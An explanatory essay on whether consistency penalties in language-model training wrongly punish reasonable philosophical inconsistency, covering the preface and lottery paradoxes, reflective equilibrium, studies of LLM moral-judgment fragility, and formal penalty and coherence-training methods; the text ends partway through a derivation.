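# Should a Model Be Penalised for Inconsistent Philosophical Beliefs? Paradoxes, Reasonable Inconsistency and Consistency Training

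## Belief, confidence and the demand for consistency

Consistency training teaches a language model (a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that writes text in answer to questions) by rewarding it for answers that agree with one another. It usually uses a consistency penalty, a deduction from the model's score when its answers contradict one another. The method suits subjects without an answer key. Philosophy is an obvious candidate because philosophers have no agreed answers about free will or abortion. But some philosophers hold that a careful thinker may knowingly keep beliefs that cannot all be true. If they are right, the penalty will sometimes lower a model's score for reasoning well.

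A model might answer a hundred philosophical questions, on ethics, knowledge, time and personal identity, and give decent reasons for each answer. A program that checks for logical consistency might then show that the answers cannot all be true, though nobody knows which are false. Whether an examiner should mark the model down depends on things the program does not check, such as how confident the model was in each answer and whether it would have answered the same way if the questions had been worded differently.

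### The vocabulary

A *belief set* is all the statements that a person or a model accepts as true, taken together. For a model, "accepts" has to mean something that an examiner can observe, roughly what the model asserts when people ask. Suppose a model's belief set includes these three statements:

1. It is wrong to cause an animal great suffering for a pleasure one could easily do without.
2. Buying cheap chicken causes an animal great suffering for a pleasure one could easily do without.
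3. Buying cheap chicken is not wrong.

An *inconsistent set* is a set of statements that cannot all be true under the assumed logic. These three statements form a *minimal inconsistent set*, because removing any one of them leaves two that could both be true. Adding a fourth statement, "time is real", leaves the set inconsistent but no longer minimal, because the other three conflict without it. An examiner who finds the minimal set knows which statements conflict, but not which one is false. A vegetarian will drop the third statement, while other people will drop the first or dispute the second.

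A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a statement, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks it 95 per cent likely that octopuses feel pain has a credence of 0.95 in that statement. On the *threshold view of belief*, also called the Lockean thesis, to believe a statement is to have a credence in it above some fixed level. If that level is 0.9, this person believes that octopuses feel pain, but someone with a credence of 0.85 does not.

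According to the *conjunction rule*, whoever rationally believes A and rationally believes B may believe "A and B". For example, someone who rationally believes that octopuses feel pain, and that lobsters do, may believe that both do. The rule conflicts with the threshold view, obvious as it seems. If a thinker has a credence of 0.92 in each of two unrelated claims, the chance that both are true is 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85, which is below the threshold of 0.9. The thinker therefore believes each claim but not their conjunction, without having made an arithmetic mistake. Much of the dispute over rational inconsistency is about which of the two principles to give up.

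*Explosion* is the classical rule that a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose that God exists and that God does not exist. If God exists, then either God exists or the moon is made of cheese, because an "either-or" statement needs only one true side. But God does not exist, so the moon must be made of cheese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces this argument to William of Soissons in the twelfth century, and adds that explosion became orthodox only with the mathematical logic of the late nineteenth century. It gives Niels Bohr's model of the atom as an example of an inconsistent theory that physicists used without inferring every statement about electrons from it. In that model an electron circles the nucleus without radiating energy, although Maxwell's equations, which formed part of the theory, require an orbiting electron to radiate.

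Explosion also needs a contradiction to start from, and the three statements about chicken do not contain one until someone combines the first two and concludes that buying cheap chicken is wrong. A thinker who refuses to combine beliefs freely can therefore hold inconsistent beliefs without ever reaching the absurd conclusions that explosion allows.

### Unwitting and knowing inconsistency

The inconsistency people attribute to a model can be unwitting or knowing. It is unwitting when the verdict changes because the examiner rewords the question or lists the options in another order. The two answers usually come from separate conversations, so the model never had both in view. Inconsistency is knowing when a thinker has every claim in view, sees that they cannot all be true, and keeps them all because each seems too well supported to drop.

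Researchers have documented unwitting inconsistency at length. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put moral dilemmas to ten frontier models in about 1.35 million trials, asking in some whether the model approved of a course of action and in others whether it opposed it. A model with a settled judgment should give opposite answers to the two questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, tended to answer "no" to both. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible distortion, the gap between its two verdicts was 0.91, of which 0.70 came from a bias toward the word "no" and 0.21 from a bias toward whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no gap on the same comparison (0.08). But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced everything else, the model leaned by 0.42 toward whichever answer affirmed the proposal.

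Huang also had the models rate the same courses of action on numerical scales, in 24 differently worded forms. Their positions held fairly steady, with a spread of 0.10 to 0.21 across forms. Many of these models therefore seem to have had a stable leaning that the yes/no format distorted. An examiner who treats two "no" answers as conflicting beliefs may be mistaking an effect of the format for a belief.

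Two answers are inconsistent only if they answer the same question, and that can be hard to judge. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had four models from 2024 and 2025 assign the blame. Cosmetic edits to the story changed the verdict in 7.5 per cent of cases, which is hardly more than noise, since the models changed their verdicts on 4 to 13 per cent of texts when given the identical text again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed the verdict in 24.3 per cent of cases. Changing the task itself, for instance by asking for the explanation before the verdict or by giving no instructions at all, had the largest effect, and only 35.7 per cent of verdicts were the same in all three set-ups. But a story retold in the third person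 is arguably not quite the same story, because a reader can learn something from how a narrator defends himself. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat the narrator's perspective as a cue about the social situation.

Order and wording also shift people's moral judgments, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the effect is larger in language models. Huang, relying on earlier work, says the models' yes/no bias is far larger than any found in people. Either way, such flips seem hard to defend, because the order of the options is no reason to think an action right or wrong.

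The philosophical case for tolerance concerns knowing inconsistency, and it rests on four old puzzles.

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who has good grounds for every statement in a book but, having found mistakes in earlier books, also has good grounds to believe that this one contains at least one false statement. Makinson adds that a philosopher who expects some of their present views to turn out wrong is "simply being sensible and honest", even though that philosopher's beliefs cannot all be true. The examiner could reproduce the case with a hundred-and-first question, "Are all your other answers correct?" A model that replies "no" makes its answers inconsistent, even if the first hundred were consistent.

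In the lottery paradox, a thousand people hold one ticket each and exactly one ticket will win. It seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, yet those thousand beliefs cannot all be true.

The sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap, starts from two plausible claims, that one grain of sand is not a heap and that adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. If we apply the second claim enough times, it follows that a million grains are not a heap either.

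The liar is the sentence "This sentence is not true". Anyone who supposes that it is true has to conclude that it isn't, and anyone who supposes that it isn't has to conclude that it is.

The preface and lottery paradoxes depend on the thinker being less than certain. The sorites paradox comes from vague words and the liar paradox from a sentence about itself, and more evidence would not obviously help with either. An argument for tolerating inconsistency in the preface paradox may therefore not apply to the sorites.

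Philosophers also disagree about whether inconsistency is excusable when the believer knows about it. *The preface paradox dissolved* (1987) describes a conflict between a person's duty to give up one of her inconsistent beliefs and her right to keep any belief that is rational. A doctoral dissertation, *Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991), argues that a person can rationally believe an inconsistent set of statements only if she does not know it is inconsistent. By contrast, Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, sets out criteria for when a person may reasonably keep a set she knows to be inconsistent.

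The dissertation's view might look like good news for the model that answers "no" twice, which after all did not know.

But the people excused in the dissertation have reasons for each of their beliefs and haven't noticed that the beliefs conflict. Mathematicians were in this position when they assumed that every condition defines a set, before Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from the assumption. A model whose verdict depends on the word "no" has no comparable reason for its verdict.

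### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers meet inconsistency constantly, because their main method, reflective equilibrium, is to find and resolve it. John Rawls described the method in 1971, and Knight, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, calls it the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. The thinker starts with considered judgments, which are those she makes when she is well informed, calm and has no personal stake. She then looks for general principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one or the other, and she keeps revising until they agree.

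In a stock example, a sheriff can prevent a deadly riot by hanging an innocent man. If the hanging would produce the most welfare, the principle that one should always maximise welfare requires it, but nearly everyone judges it wrong. The principle, the supposition about welfare and the judgment form a minimal inconsistent set. A philosopher may amend the principle or accept that the sheriff should hang the man. Narrow reflective equilibrium allows only small repairs to the initial judgments. The wide version, which Rawls favoured, also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology, and it leaves every judgment open to revision.

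This process takes time, and in the meantime the thinker knowingly holds claims that clash. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a formal model that separates the equilibrium from the process of reaching it, and in its computer simulations the back-and-forth adjustment could improve a thinker's commitments. A penalty that treats every stage as the last one would push an AI model to drop whichever claim is easiest to drop. Rawls was willing to discard judgments made with hesitation, but Knight reports the objection that a half-formed conviction may find support later in the process, and that discarding it at the start only builds in the distortions the method was meant to correct.

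Most defenders of the method also refuse to exclude inconsistent judgments at the outset. They hold that what counts as consistency should be settled along the way, in light of all the relevant theory. Carlsmith makes a similar remark in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* about extending a concept such as honesty to unfamiliar cases, where the standards of consistency can also be disputed. Someone who builds classical logic into an automatic checker has decided in advance what counts as consistency for the model.

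### Why trainers reach for consistency

Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, compares philosophy with other subjects that are hard to grade. Nobody can grade a forecast about 2040 today, but a trainer can grade short-range forecasts, or old ones, and hope that the skill carries over. Philosophy, and especially ethics, never provides such feedback. Recording where philosophers' opinions converge doesn't establish that they have converged on the truth.

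The alternatives are expensive or a long way off. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, describes a process in which human philosophers grade the reasoning of AI systems, and the best of those systems grade the next generation. He also describes Carl Shulman's plan to build several superintelligent systems that weigh intuition and simplicity differently, see which does best on questions with checkable answers, and trust that one on philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60 per cent chance that people could, at least in principle, build an AI system able to answer the big moral questions correctly.

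Consistency can already be checked, and few other signals in philosophy are both so easy to obtain and so hard to dispute. A checker can establish that at least one of the three statements about chicken is false without having an opinion about eating meat.

If a set of beliefs is inconsistent, at least one of them is false, but the beliefs in a consistent set can all be false too. A strict utilitarian and a strict Kantian can both pass every consistency check while disagreeing about the sheriff case, and at most one of them is right. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* presents the method as an account of justification "as contrasted with an account of truth". Bentham's Bulldog raises the same worry about AI systems, whose reflection might make their beliefs cohere without correcting wrong starting points. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De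 Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) provides some experimental support for the distinction. Training a model to argue moral dilemmas reduced how often reordering the options changed its verdict in ambiguous cases, from 14.3 to 6.6 per cent, but did not improve its moral judgment.

People who start out confused about philosophy can come to find quite different systems compelling, depending on which arguments and teachers they met first. A model trained to sound plausible could adopt any of these systems, and adding consistency checks would rule out only the incoherent ones. It may be safer to leave the checks out of training and use them afterwards to find mistakes in a model that learned to reason by other means. If the model failed a check, an examiner would then reread its answers before penalising it.

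## Building a consistency penalty for philosophical answers

Whether the checks run during training or afterwards, someone has to build them. The free will debate makes a good test case, because three of its best-known claims cannot all be true:

- *Determinism*: the distant past and the laws of nature together fix everything people do.
- *Incompatibilism*: if they fix everything people do, nobody ever acts freely.
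- *Freedom*: people sometimes act freely.

Determinism, incompatibilism and the claim that we have free will each have serious defenders. Together they form a minimal inconsistent set, meaning that all three can't be true but any two can. A hard determinist rejects free will, a compatibilist rejects incompatibilism, and a libertarian (in the non-political sense) rejects determinism. To penalise a model that affirms all three, the builder has to decide what counts as affirming a claim, which logic and which judge to use to detect the conflict, and how large the penalty should be.

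### What to ask the model for

Yes/no verdicts are the easiest answers for a program to compare, but they discard the most information. A model with a credence of 0.55 in determinism and a model with a credence of 0.99 both answer yes, and Huang's trials showed how much the format alone can change a verdict. Credences preserve the difference between the two models. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) treats the probability that a model's next word will be "yes" as its degree of belief. An examiner can do the same or ask the model for a number.

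Arguments take more work to compare than verdicts, but they show what a model means by its claims. Suppose it defends freedom by pointing out that people often act without anyone forcing them, and defends incompatibilism by saying that a free agent must be able to do otherwise. It is then using "freely" in two senses, so its three answers may not conflict, which an examiner who collected only verdicts would miss. But a fluent argument can mislead whoever grades it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that people are particularly susceptible to plausible-sounding rationales when they judge consistency from a model's explanations.

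Penalising a model for inconsistent beliefs also presupposes that it has beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that some language models do and some don't. On its account, a toaster is not irrational, because the norms of rationality apply only to systems with states whose function is to be true. A belief is defective if it is false, but imagining that you are a head chef is not a mistake. A model that has only learned to predict text has states whose function is to predict text, so a false state that predicts well is not defective. Later training that rewards truthful answers can change their function, and Hofweber and colleagues think the states may then become beliefs.

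That is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but less clear for one about free will, where the people who rate a model's answers cannot tell which ones are true.

A more recent approach is to set aside the nature of belief and test whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including a stated probability, a plain decision and a series of bets. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

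This worked well with the most capable models. Given two cases, the prediction ranked them correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the best models, one stated probability carried over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were harder to predict, and they often required more confidence before acting when the same decision was framed as a bet. So a strong model's stated credence is probably a fair summary of what drives its other answers. But all three domains have facts that the answers can track, so we can't assume that a single number would predict a model's answers about free will equally well.

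In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case several times from scratch, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from which stretch of reasoning the model had happened to produce. An examiner who asks a model about determinism, incompatibilism and freedom in separate conversations is therefore comparing conclusions from three different stretches of reasoning. Asking about all three in one conversation removes this source of variation, but it also lets the model see the conflict, so the examiner learns only about knowing inconsistency, not the unwitting kind.

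### The logic and the judge

The three claims conflict in any standard logic, but which other combinations conflict depends on the logic. In propositional logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Incompatibilism is the claim that if the past fixes everything people do, then people never act freely. A model that denies it therefore counts as asserting both that the past fixes everything people do and that people sometimes act freely.

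A philosopher might reject determinism because of quantum physics, believe that people act freely, and reject incompatibilism because she thinks they could have acted freely even if the past had fixed everything. This is an ordinary compatibilist position, but a propositional checker would report a contradiction. It would treat incompatibilism as the conditional "if determinism is true, no one acts freely", and in propositional logic, denying that conditional implies that determinism is true.

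Philosophers read incompatibilism as the claim that no possible world where the past fixes everything contains a free act. On that reading, answering yes to determinism, free will and incompatibilism is the only inconsistent combination of the eight possible. On the propositional reading, four combinations are inconsistent. A builder can encode the philosophers' reading in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, or just write down the forbidden combination by hand.

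Pres and colleagues list the options for checking whether the answers are consistent: a program, a model trained on human ratings of consistency, a language model following written instructions, or the model being tested. A program is reliable once someone has translated the answers into logic, but most of the philosophical mistakes will happen in that translation. A language model can read ordinary English and may catch the two senses of "freely", but it has its own biases about what counts as a contradiction. If it is checking its own answers, it may misread a claim the same way when answering and when checking.

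The judge must also look at enough answers at once. Many checkers compare answers only two at a time, and these would pass all three free will claims, since any two of them can be true together. Checking triples would catch the conflict, but a hundred answers contain 161,700 triples, compared with 4,950 pairs. The author in Makinson's preface case would pass any check that left out even one of the book's statements.

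### The penalty as a formula

Pres and colleagues start from the observation that standard training scores each answer alone, so that a fault which lies between two answers never shows up. They propose a function, φ (phi), over a whole group of questions and answers. It equals 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. In their notation,

φ(x₁…xₙ, y₁…yₙ) = 1[R(x₁…xₙ) → S(y₁…yₙ)] − 1

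Here the x's are questions and the y's are the model's answers. R is a relation among the questions, and S is the relation the answers should have whenever R holds. The bracket equals 1 if the conditional inside it is true and 0 if it is false. For free will, R holds when the three questions are about determinism, incompatibilism and freedom, and S holds when the answers do not affirm all three. The same template can catch unwitting inconsistency. For example, R could hold when two users ask the same question but reveal different opinions, and S when both get the same answer.

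With incompatibilism read as a claim about possibility, φ scores some possible sets of answers like this:

| Determinism | Incompatibilism | Freedom | Position | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | none (inconsistent) | −1 |
| no | yes | yes | libertarian | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | compatibilist | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | hard determinist | 0 |
| no | no | yes | compatibilist, open future | 0 |
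| "it's debated" | "it's debated" | "it's debated" | none | 0 |

A model's answers vary from run to run, so the penalty uses the average of φ. Suppose that in separate conversations the model affirms determinism 80 per cent of the time, incompatibilism 70 per cent and freedom 90 per cent. The probability that it affirms all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, so the average of φ is −0.504.

This number has to be combined with the ordinary training objective, L(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters. Pres and colleagues offer three ways to do this.

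One option is a hard constraint, which maximises L(θ) subject to the average of φ being 0. The model may never contradict itself, even if this lowers L(θ). Ordinary training methods cannot easily enforce this, so in practice a builder applies the constraint when the model answers, by discarding every set of answers that violates it. In the example, that would be about half of what the model produces.

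Another option is a weighted term, where the model maximises L(θ) + λ × (average of φ). The weight λ (lambda) sets how heavily inconsistency is penalised. If raters like to hear that people act freely, dropping that claim altogether might lower L by 0.3, but it would also remove a penalty of 0.504 × λ. The model therefore scores higher by staying inconsistent unless λ is above roughly 0.6. A builder can train this version by reinforcement learning, with φ as the reward.

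The last is projection. The builder finds the contradiction-free distribution of answers closest to the model's current one, measures the distance between them by Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), and trains the model to reduce it. For free will, the builder finds this distribution by removing the cases where the model affirms all three claims and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. The model would then affirm determinism about 60 per cent of the time, incompatibilism 40 per cent and freedom 80 per cent. Incompatibilism falls furthest because the model affirmed it least often to begin with, and the procedure does not test whether it is false.

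Most builders generate answers, keep the consistent sets, and fine-tune the model on those. One round may not be enough, because a model that learned exactly those new rates but still answered in separate conversations would affirm all three claims about 19 per cent of the time.

Pres and colleagues warn that training on φ alone may produce answers that satisfy it by saying very little, as in the bottom row of the table. They therefore want either L(θ) to also reward helpful and specific answers, or a limit on how far the model can drift from where it started. They also expect consistency constraints to sometimes make a model rigid where it should respond to context, and they leave open when that will happen. They target specific, structured inconsistencies, such as a model changing its answer to please the user, and do not argue that language models should be perfectly consistent.

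That restraint is needed more in philosophy than in most subjects. The deduction for affirming all three free will claims is −1, the same as for saying that Paris both is and is not in France.

### A loss built from logic

φ looks at finished answers. The loss that Calanzone and colleagues use works directly on the model's probabilities, which lets a trainer adjust the model smoothly. (A loss is a number that training tries to reduce.)

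Earlier systems relied on an external program for the logic. REFLEX, from 2023, built a graph of a model's beliefs and the implications between them, then ran a solver that flipped answers to make them as consistent as possible. Calanzone and colleagues note that a solver can guarantee consistency within one call but not between calls, and that training a model through a solver is hard, so they wanted the model itself to learn the rule.

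Their own example concerns daffodils. Take the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal", and suppose the model gives 0.9 to "a daffodil is a flower" and 0.6 to "a daffodil is mortal". Four combinations of true and false are possible, and three of them obey the rule:

- flower and mortal: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54
- not a flower but mortal: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06
- neither: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04

These add up to 0.64, the probability that the model's beliefs obey the rule. The loss is the negative logarithm of that sum, here about 0.45. It reaches zero when the model gives no probability to a flower that is not mortal.

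The model can lower the loss to about 0.05 by raising its credence that daffodils are mortal to 0.95. It could lower the loss just as much by reducing its credence that daffodils are flowers to 0.1. Calanzone and colleagues deal with this by adding known facts from a database, so that the credence in "a daffodil is a flower" stays fixed and only the one about mortality can change. Philosophy has no such database, so a builder who applied the loss to free will would have to choose one of the three claims to hold fixed or let training change any of them.

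The method works where facts are available. Calanzone and colleagues trained a small question-answering model on facts about seven kinds of thing and tested it on facts about 85 kinds. The rate at which its answers satisfied implications rose from 0.83 to 0.99, compared with 0.91 for the same model with an external solver.

The choice of rules used in training greatly affected the consistency of Llama 2, a family of models from 2023. When the 7-billion-parameter version was trained only on implications, it followed them almost perfectly, but its score for treating a statement and its negation as opposites fell from 0.34 to 0.01. Training on both implication and negation brought the negation score to 0.82 and raised the average over all the tests from 0.41 to 0.80. The 70-billion-parameter version averaged 0.55 without this training. Consistency under one rule evidently does not bring consistency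 under the others, and a set of philosophical beliefs involves many rules.

In the free will example, the loss is −ln(1 − 0.504), or about 0.70. This equals the distance that the projection method has to close, so the two approaches minimise the same quantity here.

They also share a weakness. The figure of 0.504 comes from multiplying the three probabilities as if the claims were independent, and Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can bias what the model learns. Suppose a philosopher is certain that exactly one of the three claims is false but has no idea which, so her credence in each is two thirds. She has made no mistake, and she gives zero probability to all three being true. But the loss multiplies her three credences, gets about 0.30, and gives her a penalty of 0.35. The penalty disappears only if she becomes certain that some particular claim is false.

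### Why coherence might lead to truth

So far the penalty only removes contradictions. Some researchers hope it can also improve accuracy, because models trained to make their answers fit together have become more accurate with no outside help.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave a pre-trained model a pile of claims without labels and had it search for the best set of labels, true or false. The search maximised a score with two parts:

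U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of inconsistencies)

where α sets the balance. Mutual predictability measures how confidently the model can guess each label from all the others. It pushes the labels towards a single concept, such as mathematical correctness, that makes sense of all of them. Alone it has a silly solution, which is to label everything "true". The consistency part rules that out by insisting, for instance, that two different answers to a sum cannot both be right. Consistency alone would not pick out the right answers either.

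With both parts in place, the model did as well as one trained on the correct labels, both at judging school mathematics and at spotting common misconceptions. In another test, the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. The method was 80 per cent accurate. Human annotators were about 60 per cent accurate, and their labels were perfectly consistent.

Wen and colleagues then built a task to make the method fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. It did no better than chance, because its concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. The method draws out concepts that a model already has and that are natural to it. A pre-trained model surely has a concept of what a compatibilist would say, and probably one of what most philosophers would say. We don't know whether it also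 has a concept of what is true about free will, or whether the search would find that concept.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under a starting model. The joint probability is the probability of one answer, times the probability of the next given that one, and so on. In their toy example, 30 per cent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, while the rest divide evenly among four other combinations, including mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer, even though mustard and ketchup are each more popular than mayonnaise when the two questions are considered separately. Its joint probability is 30 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for each other combination.

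A more probable set of answers takes fewer bits to write down, so searching for coherence amounts to searching for a simple pattern behind the answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that, if one prefers answers with short descriptions, a certain guarantee of accuracy is strongest when the starting model is as close as possible to the process that produced the correct answers. In practice, they recommend starting from a pre-trained language model, so the supervision comes from the text it was trained on.

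They caution that the theorem concerns only a lower limit on accuracy in the worst cases, and that another method might do better in typical ones. They did not run that comparison. In their own experiment, a small model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent over forty rounds. In early trials, though, the procedure sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of answers that they think were coherent but bad, and they had to keep mixing in samples from the original model to steady it.

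The theorem defines accuracy as agreement with the process that generated the data, which is a problem for philosophy. That process can be a reliable source of right answers in arithmetic, but in philosophy it is mostly people writing down what they think. A coherent model would therefore come to resemble those people, and a guarantee of that is worth much less than a guarantee of right answers.

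Coherence in this sense also differs from logical consistency. If many people believe all three free will claims without noticing the conflict, then affirming all three is predictable, and could score well on coherence while still receiving −1 from φ.

Qiu and colleagues connect their theory to reflective equilibrium and present the theory's link with accuracy as support for that method. They tested the link in mathematics, where truths do fit together. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made a similar claim about truth in general, saying that "all the true things are connected in the world" while lies don't fit in.

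### Truths that may not fit together

In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz doubts that Amodei's remark holds everywhere. He grants that it holds in geography, where truths are consistent and also support one another, so that a lost one can be recovered from the rest. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a noughts-and-crosses grid contains exactly one x. Someone who knows that the x is not in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row can work out that it is not in the right-hand column. A detective relies on the same property when a liar's story eventually contradicts a fact she is sure of.

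Ethics and politics may be different. Queloz draws on value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who hold that there are many distinct values, that these often conflict, and that they can't all be measured on a common scale. For example, I might believe that I ought to tell a friend the truth for the sake of honesty, and that I ought not to for the sake of kindness. On the pluralist view both beliefs can be true, so discovering the conflict is no evidence that either is mistaken and no reason to become less confident in either. I still have to act, and the belief I act against stays with me as regret, or as a sense that I owe somebody an apology.

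If that is right, a trainer who removes inconsistent value judgments damages the model's picture of ethics. Queloz makes this complaint about a team that extracted norms from a language model and filtered them for consistency. He has more sympathy for a dataset that lists the competing values at stake in 31,000 everyday situations and leaves the conflicts in.

A builder can accommodate part of this without deciding whether the pluralists are right. "In light of honesty I ought to tell her" and "in light of kindness I ought not to" are consistent, just as a film can be good for its acting and bad for its script. A contradiction appears only when someone drops the qualifiers and asks for a flat yes or no to "ought I to tell her?". Most value monists, who think that everything good comes down to one thing, will say that this flat question has one right answer. Pluralists will reply that even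 then it may be true both that I ought to tell her and that I ought not to. A φ that accepts only flat verdicts therefore builds in the monists' view, while one that keeps the qualifiers is neutral between the two views and produces fewer contradictions.

Queloz's objection does not obviously apply to free will. It rests on Thomas Nagel's idea that evaluative beliefs do not try to describe a single world. Claims about determinism do try to describe one, and claims about freedom seem to as well, so at least one of the three claims is false even if nobody can say which. If the third claim had been that people sometimes deserve blame, the set would have been partly ethical, and a builder would have less reason to trust the −1 penalty.

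## Recognising the preface and lottery patterns

The three free will claims form a short inconsistent set, and a thinker who is nearly certain of all three has made a mistake somewhere. The author in the preface paradox and the ticket buyer in the lottery paradox also hold beliefs that cannot all be true. But they hold hundreds or thousands of them, and each can be almost certain without any mistake. An examiner can often tell which situation a model is in by counting the conflicting statements and adding up the doubts about them. (The *doubt* in a statement is one minus the credence in it, so a credence of 0.99 leaves a doubt of 0.01.)

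### The book

Makinson took his example from a real preface. In his 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics, R. L. Wilder thanked the people who had helped him and took the blame for "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein". Authors more often write "any errors which remain", which leaves open whether there are any. Makinson thinks that authors who go as far as Wilder often mean it. The author in his paradox believes each statement in her new book, from s₁ to sₙ. Because readers found mistakes in her earlier books, she also believes that at least one of these statements is false. She knows that these n + 1 beliefs cannot all be true.

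The preface pattern is easy to confuse with ordinary caution. A traveller who says "I believe there is a train at 10.15, but I could be wrong" grants only that a mistake is possible. The author of the preface believes that her book does contain a mistake, so an account of what "could" means will not resolve the inconsistency in her beliefs.

Suppose the book makes 300 claims and she has a credence of 0.99 in each. Suppose also that the claims are independent, so the truth of some has no bearing on the truth of the others. The chance that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so her credence that at least one is false should be about 0.951. If believing something requires a credence above 0.95, she believes all 300 claims and also believes that at least one is false. She should expect about three mistakes, since 300 × 0.01 is 3. Her 301 beliefs form a minimal inconsistent set, because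 dropping any one of them, whether a claim or the preface, leaves 300 that could all be true.

The result depends on the claims being independent. If all 300 came from a single archive with a 1 per cent chance of being a forgery, and nothing else could have gone wrong, they would all be true or all be false. The chance that all of them are true would then be 0.99, and the author would not be justified in believing that her book contains a mistake.

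An examiner might ask a model a hundred philosophical questions and then ask whether all its answers are correct. If the model has a credence of 0.97 in each answer and the answers are independent, the chance that all are correct is about 0.048, and it should reply "no". But philosophical opinions tend to be correlated, since someone who is wrong about utilitarianism will also be wrong about many particular cases. If the hundred answers fall into ten equal groups, and the answers in each group are all true or all false together, the chance that all are correct is about 0.74. The model would then be wrong to reply "no", even though its credence in each answer is still 0.97.

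### The lottery

Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961, four years before the preface paradox. Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Acceptance*, starts from a threshold for accepting statements and designs a lottery in which it leads to inconsistent beliefs. Suppose you accept any statement with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε (epsilon) is the largest doubt you will tolerate. A fair lottery has 1/ε tickets, rounded up if necessary, and one winner. Each ticket has a probability of at least 1 − ε of losing, so you accept of each one that it will lose. But you also accept that one of them will win.

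In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each statement of the form "this ticket loses" has a probability of 0.999. Raising the threshold for belief to any level below 1 doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a bigger lottery. With a threshold of 1, a rational person would believe nothing that was even slightly uncertain, as Lissia and Sprenger (2024) point out in *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox*.

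Kyburg distinguishes the inconsistency in these cases from a worse kind, accepting a single statement that contradicts itself, such as "it is raining and it is not raining". That statement could never be probable. Neither the ticket buyer nor the person with the three beliefs about chicken has accepted a statement of this kind.

Kyburg's example from science is measurement. A physicist can be sure of each reading that it lies within three standard deviations of the true value. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, about 0.3 per cent of readings lie further out, and among a thousand readings the chance of at least one doing so is about 93 per cent. The physicist often has no reason to suspect one reading more than another, and so can't follow the usual advice for resolving an inconsistency, which is to find the faulty entry and remove it.

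The lottery pattern can also arise without a lottery. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (Doerpmund, 2013) repeats an example from the computer scientist David Poole, in which a reasoning program knows only that Tweety is a bird. The program concludes that Tweety is not an emu or a penguin, because most birds fly, and not a hummingbird, because most birds are larger. But every kind of bird is unusual in some way, which is why it has its own name, so the program ends up denying that Tweety is any kind of bird.

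Many philosophical questions fit the lottery pattern. Suppose a model thinks that exactly one of 25 theories of consciousness is true and gives each a credence of 0.04. If an examiner asks about the theories one at a time, the model can reasonably answer "false" 25 times.

### Adding up the doubts

Both paradoxes involve a limit on how confident one can coherently be in the members of an inconsistent set. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, explains the main step with a matchbox. Two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, lie lengthwise in a box 1 unit long, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. If the lengths stand for credences in two statements, A and B, and the overlap stands for the credence that both are true, then that credence is at least 0.7. The doubt in "A and B" is therefore at most 0.3, which is the doubt in A (0.1) plus the doubt in B (0.2).

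Adding a third statement raises the doubt in the whole by at most the doubt in that statement, and so on for any number. Writing u for doubt,

u(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ)

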